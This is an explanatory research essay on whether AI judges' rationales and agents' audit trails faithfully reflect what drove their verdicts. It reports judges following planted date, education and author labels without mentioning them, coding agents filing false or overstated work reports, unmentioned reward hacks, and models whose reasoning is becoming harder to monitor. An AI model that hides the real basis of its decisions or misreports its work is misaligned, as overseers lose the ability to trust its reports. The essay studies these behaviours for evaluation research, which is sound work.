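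An agent can also recognise that its evidence is useless and keep searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant pages. The agents whose judgments they recorded called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most rarely stopped even after five in a row. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions. It had answered only one of those questions at the same point when it was free to keep searching.

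When smaller models were told how many actions they had, they answered only on the last one. When the limit doubled from eight to sixteen, they called the failing tool about twice as often and did no better. With the limit of eight, some of these models were as accurate as when an outside program made them answer after five useless results in a row, so accuracy couldn't show whether a model had stopped because of the evidence or the limit. Changing the limit revealed the difference, because the stopping point stayed the same only under the outside program's rule.

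## Whether a judge's written reasoning explains its verdict

By changing only the limit on actions, Zhang and colleagues learned what made their agents stop. Researchers can test a judge's rationale in a similar way by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the date on an answer. If the verdict changes, the date was one of its causes, and a faithful rationale would mention it.

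### Swapping the labels

In the usual version, a judge compares the same two answers twice. The first time, labels date answer 1 to 2025 and answer 2 to 1950. The second time, the researchers swap the labels. These labels are called cues. The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change after the swap. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that cite the cue as a reason.

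Here is how an invented judge might handle ten pairs of answers.

| What the judge chose | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer 1 both times | 3 |
| Answer 2 both times | 2 |
| Whichever answer had the 2025 label | 4 |
| Whichever answer had the 1950 label | 1 |

The verdict changed for five of the ten pairs, so the verdict shift rate is 50%. If two of the judge's 20 rationales mention the date, the cue acknowledgment rate is 10%. If the rationales were perfectly faithful, ten of them would mention the date, two for each pair where it decided the verdict, so the rate would be 50% rather than 100%.

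The two studies that introduced these measures define the shift rate this way but calculate it from totals:

shift = share choosing answer 1 when its label is 2025 − share choosing answer 1 when its label is 1950

For the invented judge, that is 70% − 40% = 30 points. Changes towards the older label cancel changes towards the newer one, so this figure measures a consistent preference and can understate how many verdicts changed. Half of it, 15 points, is the favoured label's advantage over an even split. Answers with the 2025 label won 13 of the 20 comparisons, or 65%.

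### Judges that follow a label without mentioning it

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum (the ELI5 dataset) and 100 pairs of short stories (LitBench). GPT-4o chose the first answer to a question 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

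Labels about the author also shifted verdicts. Gemini's largest shift, 22 points, came from labelling one story as human and the other as the work of a language model. GPT-4o shifted by 18 points towards answers labelled as coming from an "expert" over those labelled as coming from an unknown source. Several other shifts were only 3 or 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. Across about 3,400 judgments, no rationale mentioned a label. The judges cited clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

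*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covered six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for dates. GPT-4o's figures are the same as in the earlier study, so they aren't independent confirmation.

| Judge | Shift on questions | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift on stories | Rationales mentioning the date |
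|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, never mentioned the date either. Its shift on stories was 71 points, which means stories labelled 2025 won more than 85% of its comparisons.

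Qwen3's rationales may be reporting the date's influence accurately, since 57% of them (114 of 200) mention it. The 32-point shift means that the date decided the verdict in at least 32 of the 100 pairs, which account for at least 64 rationales. The 114 mentions are enough to cover those 64, but the averages don't show whether they occurred in the cases where the date mattered.

The results for education are clearer. When Qwen3 judged stories, labelling one author educated and the other uneducated shifted its choices by 74 percentage points, so the label determined at least 148 of the 200 verdicts. Only 26 of the 200 rationales (13%) mentioned it, so at least 122 rationales left out a label that had determined the verdict.

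Mentioning a cue doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict, though. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their rationales on questions, yet their choices shifted by 0 and −3 points. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reproduces a stricter test, which counts a cue as acknowledged only if the model mentions it and uses it as a significant part of its reasoning. A rationale can also be faithful when it omits a cue that had little effect. No judge mentioned the author's gender, and the shifts for gender were small and inconsistent.

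Some of these labels could plausibly be relevant. A scientific explanation from 2025 is probably more accurate than one from 1950, and the judges couldn't have known that the dates were made up. Relying on the date may be reasonable for questions like these, but the judges should then mention it in their rationales. This justification is weaker for stories, where the judges mentioned labels less often (2% of the time on average, compared with 10% for questions) and shifted more (23 points compared with 18).

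The answer format also limits what these results can show. Both studies asked for the choice first and "a brief explanation" second, so the judges probably wrote the explanation after choosing. Many trained judges, including RationaleRM, write their reasons first.

### Does writing the evidence first help?

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared three procedures by having five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge pairs of document summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. The summaries were close to equivalent. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

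In the simplest procedure, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In another, it had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the most demanding, it had to write notes on those four criteria with supporting quotations, then score the summaries from the notes, which it could no longer change. The results below are for the Gemma 2 judge over 1,000 comparisons.

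| Procedure | Chose first summary, no labels | Chose first summary, labels shown | Ties, no labels | Ties, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and short explanation | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four criteria considered first | 10% | 68% | 84% | 22% |
| Quoted evidence locked first | 3% | 4% | 94% | 93% |

Thinking about criteria did not protect the judge's verdicts from the labels. Without labels, it led the judge to recognise most of the ties, but adding labels changed the verdicts even more than under the simplest procedure. Locking the evidence first nearly eliminated the labels' effect, mostly because the judge then returned ties. Ties were usually correct here, but labels will have little effect on any judge that calls nearly everything a tie. Pairs with a clear winner would better test whether the notes determine the verdict.

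The direction of the effect is less certain. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, the Gemma judge still chose the first summary 80% of the time under the simplest procedure, and the Mistral judge chose it every time under either labeling. Tapwal and colleagues describe these results as resistance to false labels in one place and as strong attachment to them in another. The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges may not have preferred what the labels described.

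Tapwal and colleagues didn't count mentions of the labels. They measured how much an explanation changed when labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same:

distance = (1 − similarity) / 2

where similarity runs from −1 to 1. They report distances of 0.75 to 0.81 and take them as substantial rewriting. But a distance of 0.78 implies a similarity of −0.56, which would make the two explanations closer to opposites than to paraphrases. That is hard to believe of two texts defending the same verdict on the same summaries, so these figures are weak evidence about faithfulness.

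All twelve judges in the three studies were general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The researchers did not train any of them with a verdict reward or an investigation reward. The results show that a judge's rationale can leave out a cause of its verdict, but they do not show whether training a judge makes this more or less common.

### What is known about reasoning models

The cue test comes from research on models that answer questions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the classic version, which adds a phrase such as "I think the answer is (A)" to a question. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that models swayed by such cues wrote step-by-step reasoning that justified their answers without mentioning the cue.

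Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the reasoning itself, for example by asking the model for its answer before it had finished reasoning. If the answer is already fixed after the first sentence, the rest of the reasoning probably didn't produce it. This resembles the evidence-removal test for investigators, but it removes the model's own words instead of the documents.

Neither study covered today's reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave such models questions with the answer embedded as a hint. According to Marioriyad and colleagues, the models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it. So reasoning written before an answer can still omit what decided that answer.

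The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes a model's written reasoning more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* cites studies in which reasoning models were more faithful than other models, though far from perfect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compares two models built from the same base, one trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers and the other by imitation. It found no meaningful difference in how often they left their biases unmentioned, although the first model favoured female applicants and the second favoured a formal writing style.

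*Biases in the Blind Spot* also suggests that artificial cues are easier for a model to recognise and mention than biases it learned in training. If so, a judge could do well on the cue test by mentioning a label in its prompt, and still never mention that it prefers long answers or a confident tone.

Recent measurements suggest that written reasoning will become a less reliable guide to what models are doing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text before further training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI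 calls both measures imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It had been more optimistic in March, when it reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that leading models had little control over their reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it could solve only problems that would take such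 a student up to about 6 minutes.

A judge model that needs to write out its reasoning to reach a verdict has to include at least some of its real reasoning in the text. If it can reach the verdict without writing, the verdict may not depend on the written reasoning. Choosing between two short stories probably never required written reasoning, which may be why the labels could affect those verdicts without appearing in the explanations. Checking a long proof is more likely to require it, but less so as models improve.

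### Would rewarding the rationale make it more faithful?

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model has access only to the text a judge writes, not the computation behind it. It can therefore score a plausible explanation above a faithful one. More generally, training that puts pressure on how reasoning looks can make the reasoning less informative. In a small Google training run that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

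This warning only partly applies to the rewards for a judge's rationale. RationaleRM, R-Align and DeepSeek's meta-verifier reward specific content, so a judge can't earn those rewards by sounding careful. But the RationaleRM reward can discourage a judge from stating the real reason for its verdict.

Suppose a judge correctly prefers answer B, but only because B has a later date. The human graders' only reason for preferring B was that A leaves out a step. A rationale that lists the date first and the missing step second has an average precision of 0.5, while one that lists only the missing step has an average precision of 1. Both verdicts are right, so the rewards equal these scores, and GRPO would reinforce the rationale that omits the judge's actual reason.

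If dates don't predict the better answer in the training cases, the verdict part of the reward discourages the judge from relying on them. Training could then reduce both the date's influence and the mentions of it, which would be fine. The bad outcome is a judge that still follows the date but has learned not to mention it, which is most likely when the date usually points to the right answer in training.

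No published study seems to have measured how often a judge acknowledges cues before and after training on its rationales. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) comes closest, using reinforcement learning to reward faithful explanations. Before training, the models rarely mentioned that a user's stated opinion had influenced them. Afterwards they did so more often, without copying more of the prompt into their explanations. The explanations also got shorter, especially when the models reported no influence. The researchers attribute this to the models avoiding false mentions.

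Rewarding this directly requires knowing whether the cue made a difference, so the trainer has to run each case with and without it. A trainer could do the same for a judge by swapping labels, but only for cues they have thought of.

A gated reward, which gives credit only when the answer is right and the reasoning supports it, may not teach a judge to tell good reasoning from bad. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Training on right answers alone often made their reasoning less consistent with their answers. With a gated reward, the models didn't learn to evaluate reasoning. They learned to follow captions and ready-made reasoning in the prompt that happened to be correct, which easily satisfied both conditions. A judge trained on cases with a reliable cue could likewise learn to follow the cue.

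Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer a more hopeful result. Their method rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. For a judge with case x, rationale z and verdict v, the information would be

I(v; z | x) = H(v | x) − H(v | x, z)

where H is uncertainty. If a judge chooses each of two answers half the time, its verdict has one bit of uncertainty, and a rationale that always reveals the choice removes all of it. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't been altered in this way.

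This reward would discourage a judge from arguing for A and then choosing B, which happened when Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone. But it wouldn't necessarily show whether a label influenced the verdict. "B is clearer" reveals the verdict just as fully as "B is newer", so both rationales could earn the same reward.

A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could take an untrained judge, one trained on verdicts, and one trained on verdicts and reasons, then show all three the same answers with the original labels and with the labels swapped. They should count mentions of the labels in the written reasoning only where the swap changed the verdict, because if a judge no longer follows the labels, its reasoning doesn't need to mention them.

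### When a valid argument is enough

A rationale is valid if its claims are true and justify the verdict, even if the judge reached the verdict for a different reason. Mathematicians often guess that a theorem is true long before they find a proof, and nobody rejects the proof for that reason.

Suppose a judge compares two explanations of why the sky is blue. It chooses one dated 2025, which is correct but badly organised, over one dated 1950, which wrongly says the sky reflects the sea.

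| What decided the verdict | Rationale | Faithful? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake | The other answer is wrong about the sea | Yes | Yes |
| The date | The other answer is wrong about the sea | No | Yes |
| The date | This answer is newer | Yes | No |
| The date | This answer is better organised | No | No |

A valid rationale is enough when others can check its claims and those claims settle the question. The first two rows are equally good for someone who only wants to know which explanation is correct. Likewise, one of ARBITER's counterexamples is just as good if the judge rejected the program for its untidy code and found the failing input afterwards.

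A judge's rationale can be accurate without justifying its verdict. Suppose a judge compares two answers, each with two real faults, and prefers the one with the newer date. It can list the older answer's faults and leave out the newer one's. If someone swaps the dates, it can list the other two faults just as accurately. Every claim in both rationales is true, but to tell whether either verdict is justified, the reader also needs to know what is wrong with the winner. Close comparisons like this are common in writing and advice, and they are also where the labels could affect the verdict most.

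Knowing that a rationale is valid also does little to help predict the judge's next verdict. A teacher who uses a judge to compare essays might find the reasoning behind each decision sound and still miss that the judge keeps favoring essays by "educated" authors in close calls. The third kind of rationale in the table is more useful here than it looks, since a reader who sees "this answer is newer" at least knows to discount the verdict.

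When a judge supplies the reward for training another model, it's possible that nobody reads the judge's rationales, and the model being trained learns from whatever affects the verdict, including anything the rationale leaves out. The verdict shift rate is useful here because measuring it requires only the verdicts.

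## What a record of searches, tests and citations can prove

An audit trail usually contains the judge's rationale and a log of each command and its output, recorded by the system that runs the judge. Only the log is independent of the judge, provided the judge can't edit it.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps separate the two. A user asked an AI assistant to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The assistant replied only that it had updated the report. One of the judge's 30 criteria was that the Amazon total in the saved report match the account data the assistant had retrieved. The report listed $1,147, but the account data came to $1,832.48, so the right verdict was "unmet".

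Someone who reads the judge's audit trail might want it to prove any of four claims.

| Claim | In this case | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made the check | It opened the report and the account data | A log that the judge can't edit |
| It reported the result correctly | It wrote $1,832.48, and the account data contained that figure | Comparing the judge's account with the log |
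| The result supports the verdict | Both totals cover the same account and the same month | Understanding what the criterion requires |
| The verdict depended on the result | If the account data had also come to $1,147, the judge would have answered "met" | Changing the data and running the judge again |

Claims lower in the table are harder to establish. However, proving that a verdict depends on a piece of information doesn't prove that the information supports it, because a verdict can depend on something irrelevant, as it did for the judges that followed made-up dates.

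### Whether the judge made the check

A log proves that a command ran, but not every command is a check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts an AI agent's action as a check of its own work only if the action comes after the work exists and seeks outside evidence about at least one requirement. Running the finished program or opening the finished file to inspect it counts. Exploring the task beforehand doesn't count, and neither does writing that the result "looks correct".

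Judges often skip checks they could make. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026), judges decided which answers to accept from simulation programs that language models had written, and one type of judge could run the program first. Claude Haiku ran it in only 41.8% of its cases and Claude Sonnet in 11 of 50, and they decided the rest by reading. Those verdicts may well be right, but a reader who knows only that the judge could run the program could easily assume that it did.

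The log can also be wrong about what reached the judge. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a pipeline that turned 30 records of agents' work into text for a judge. They required that the necessary content survive formatting, that the automatic checks cover what they were meant to cover, that a failed check stop the text from being used, and that the judge read the same version that passed. The pipeline violated all four requirements, even though its checks passed and the files' digital fingerprints matched. Two of the violations appeared only in integration tests, where a stand-in for the judge read text from a failed build and a copy that had changed after preparation. In the spending case, a log might record that the system sent the account data even though formatting had cut off the Amazon purchases.

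### Real checks with the wrong conclusion

It is unknown how often judges report checks they never ran. The best measurements of misleading reports come from studies of coding agents' reports on their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

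In one session, an agent ran a tool that checks code for faults, but kept little of the output beyond a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The agent had run the tool, but the line it kept showed only that the tool had finished.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13% misreported a number, an action or the outcome of a check. Another 8% credited real work or evidence to the wrong thing, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check, though real, had tested an older version. A log that only confirms which checks ran would miss most of these problems. The sample includes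 only problems that users noticed, so it may understate how often agents invent checks.

A model can find many unfaithful claims by comparing a report with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report for the kinds of mistakes they had identified. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

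*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports a higher failure rate in a much smaller study. Lei and Lei checked ten announcements that a coordinating agent had fixed some code, and couldn't confirm four of them in the files they named. But they found matching code elsewhere in all four cases, so the study is better evidence of wrong locations than of invented fixes. A wrong location still makes an audit trail less useful, because it sends the next reader to the wrong file.

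Deciding whether a source supports a claim is harder when the source doesn't address the claim than when it contradicts it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on whether court decisions supported legal claims. One, GLM-4.7, wrongly accepted 1.18% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 9.55% of those that the decision didn't address. In the spending case, a judge with this weakness would probably detect two different totals, but might not detect that the account data stopped halfway through February.

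If the finished work is still available, a second model can test it directly instead of relying on the record. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave seven coding models a separate critic that could run its own checks, and the models then revised their work. The share of tasks they solved rose by an average of 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on another, depending on the critic's instructions. Showing the critic the full history of the coder's actions helped on the first benchmark but had mixed results on the second, so a longer record doesn't reliably improve the review.

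### A judge that attaches receipts

The judge that Sanayei and colleagues built, called SAURON, has to check a claim at its source before using it. One model, the investigator, searches both the final files and settings and the record of the assistant's actions. It submits each piece of evidence in the form

a = (x, t, ℓ)

where x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is its location. For example, x could be that the savings goal is $20,000 and ℓ the place where the assistant's system stores that goal.

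A separate verifier retrieves whatever is at that location. If the claim is exact, a program compares it with the stored value. If it needs interpretation, a model checks it against the source text without seeing the investigator's reasoning. The verifier gives a reason for rejecting each unsupported claim, and SAURON keeps the rejected claims on record. The investigator then proposes a verdict, and another component accepts it only if the verified claims support it.

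Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists these claims and their locations. For the Amazon total, the receipt would point to $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the recorded account lookup. A reader can check the evidence without repeating the investigation. But the receipt can't show that the verdict depended on this evidence, because the investigator might have decided early and then looked for support.

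Sanayei and colleagues built SAURON by prompting existing models to play each part, without training it. They leave its use as a training reward to future work. Their experiments therefore concern how to organise a judge and don't test any of the rewards for training one.

SAURON was tested on 100 tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had already marked as met or unmet. Its F1 for finding unmet criteria was 0.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, a rival judge using the same model. SAURON gave 65 wrong verdicts to Gandalf's 121 and cost 23% less to run.

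Gandalf doesn't normally see the record of the assistant's actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of checking claims. In a more informative test on a smaller set of 860 decisions, SAURON's F1 fell by 0.15 when it couldn't search the record, but only by 0.03 when it stopped verifying claims. Dropping verification also cut its cost by 40%. Searching the record mattered much more for accuracy than verifying what the investigator wrote about it, but verification is still valuable to anyone who relies on the receipts.

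In 62 of the 65 cases where SAURON's verdicts differed from the human labels, the difference came from how the criterion was read rather than from the evidence. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave the date without the year, so SAURON marked the criterion unmet, while the human annotators accepted it.

### Planting faults in the record

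Sanayei and colleagues also tested SAURON by fault injection, which means putting known faults into otherwise suitable records. They made 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 types of fault. Each pair had a faulty and a clean version of the same task, and they wrote one criterion to test each fault.

For one type, they deleted a successful action from the record and asked whether the assistant had performed it. For another, they added a claim to the assistant's final reply, which was false in the faulty version and supported by the record in the clean one. They made the edits themselves, so they knew the right verdict for each version. On 12 of the 13 types, the faulty and clean versions required opposite verdicts, so a judge would gain nothing by always giving the same one.

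The table includes Autorubric, a judge that normally reads only the request and the final reply.

| Judge | Faults caught | Clean versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, given the full record of actions | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, given the full record of actions | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf, as normally used | 52% | 43% |

Access to the record helped Gandalf a lot, but not enough to match SAURON. When the researchers changed a stored value so that it no longer agreed with the assistant's report, Gandalf flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones, even with access to both the stored values and the record.

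This test also helps show that the verdict depends on the evidence, which a receipt can't do. The figures in the table imply that SAURON was right about both versions in at least about 95% of the pairs. For most types of fault, that means its verdict changed when the researchers changed only the evidence. The evidence-removal test for investigators worked similarly.

Real errors are harder to find than planted ones. On TRAIL, a collection of agents' mistakes annotated by people, SAURON had to locate each error and assign it to one of 21 categories. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it got both right for an average of 44% of the errors in records of general assistant tasks and 10% in records of programming tasks. The best competing method scored 25% and 6%. No one has yet trained a model against SAURON, and Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written to sway it could still mislead the parts that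 rely on a model's judgement.

### Citations that follow the wording

Like a rationale, a citation can be valid without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document that agrees and cites it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily such citations move. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage that it hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran it again. They calculated the effect of the planted words as

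effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

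The citation followed the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding right answers. None cited more faithfully, and the only clear change was that one agent did worse on the web pages, with a rate of 5.9% instead of 2.9%.

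This is the closest available evidence on whether an outcome reward improves citations, but the models were answering questions, not judging. The experiment could also have missed changes smaller than about 7 percentage points, and it gave the agents fixed passages although they had been trained to search. The planted words also make the results harder to interpret, since agents may cite a cartoon summary that contains part of the answer partly because they were told to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this happened.

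One proposal is to use the planting test in training and penalise a model when its citation changes. A judge could learn to keep its citations the same while still ignoring the cited material, so it would also need an evidence-removal test.

### When people have to justify their judgments

Organisations face a similar choice when they hold people accountable. They can assess a person's results, which psychologists call outcome accountability, or how the person reached them, which is process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that many real systems combine the two.

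Early experiments favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) told some people that they would have to answer for how they made their judgments and others that only the results would count. Accountability for the process improved some aspects of their judgment, while accountability for results tended to make it worse. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thinking mainly when people know about it before they form an opinion and the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has no known preference. Otherwise people tend to defend what they already think or tell the audience what it wants to hear.

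*Do the Right Thing* describes a version of this problem at an advertising agency, where having to justify a decision can push managers towards the style of reasoning their own colleagues favour. Researchers may prefer numbers and creative staff may prefer personal judgment, so asking for reasons can make agreement harder without improving decisions.

In later experiments, the benefit depended on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability worked better than outcome accountability when the task was relatively simple and people could consider the cues one by one. It had no such advantage when the judgment depended on how the cues combined. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying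 the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no accuracy benefit from process accountability.

Chang and colleagues (2017) found a different result in a longer forecasting study. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. People accountable for results made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for process shared their knowledge more usefully, which made other people more accurate. People accountable for both made better forecasts than those accountable only for process, and gave more useful explanations than those accountable only for results.

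These findings are only a loose guide to training AI judges. Accountability affects people because they expect someone to question them, while a training reward makes some behaviour more likely even if the judge expects nothing. A person also can't attempt the same case 16 times and learn from whichever attempt scores best. The tournament is the closest parallel, since its forecasters had months to learn from their results. But events eventually showed whether their forecasts were right, whereas an AI judge may learn from wrong labels.
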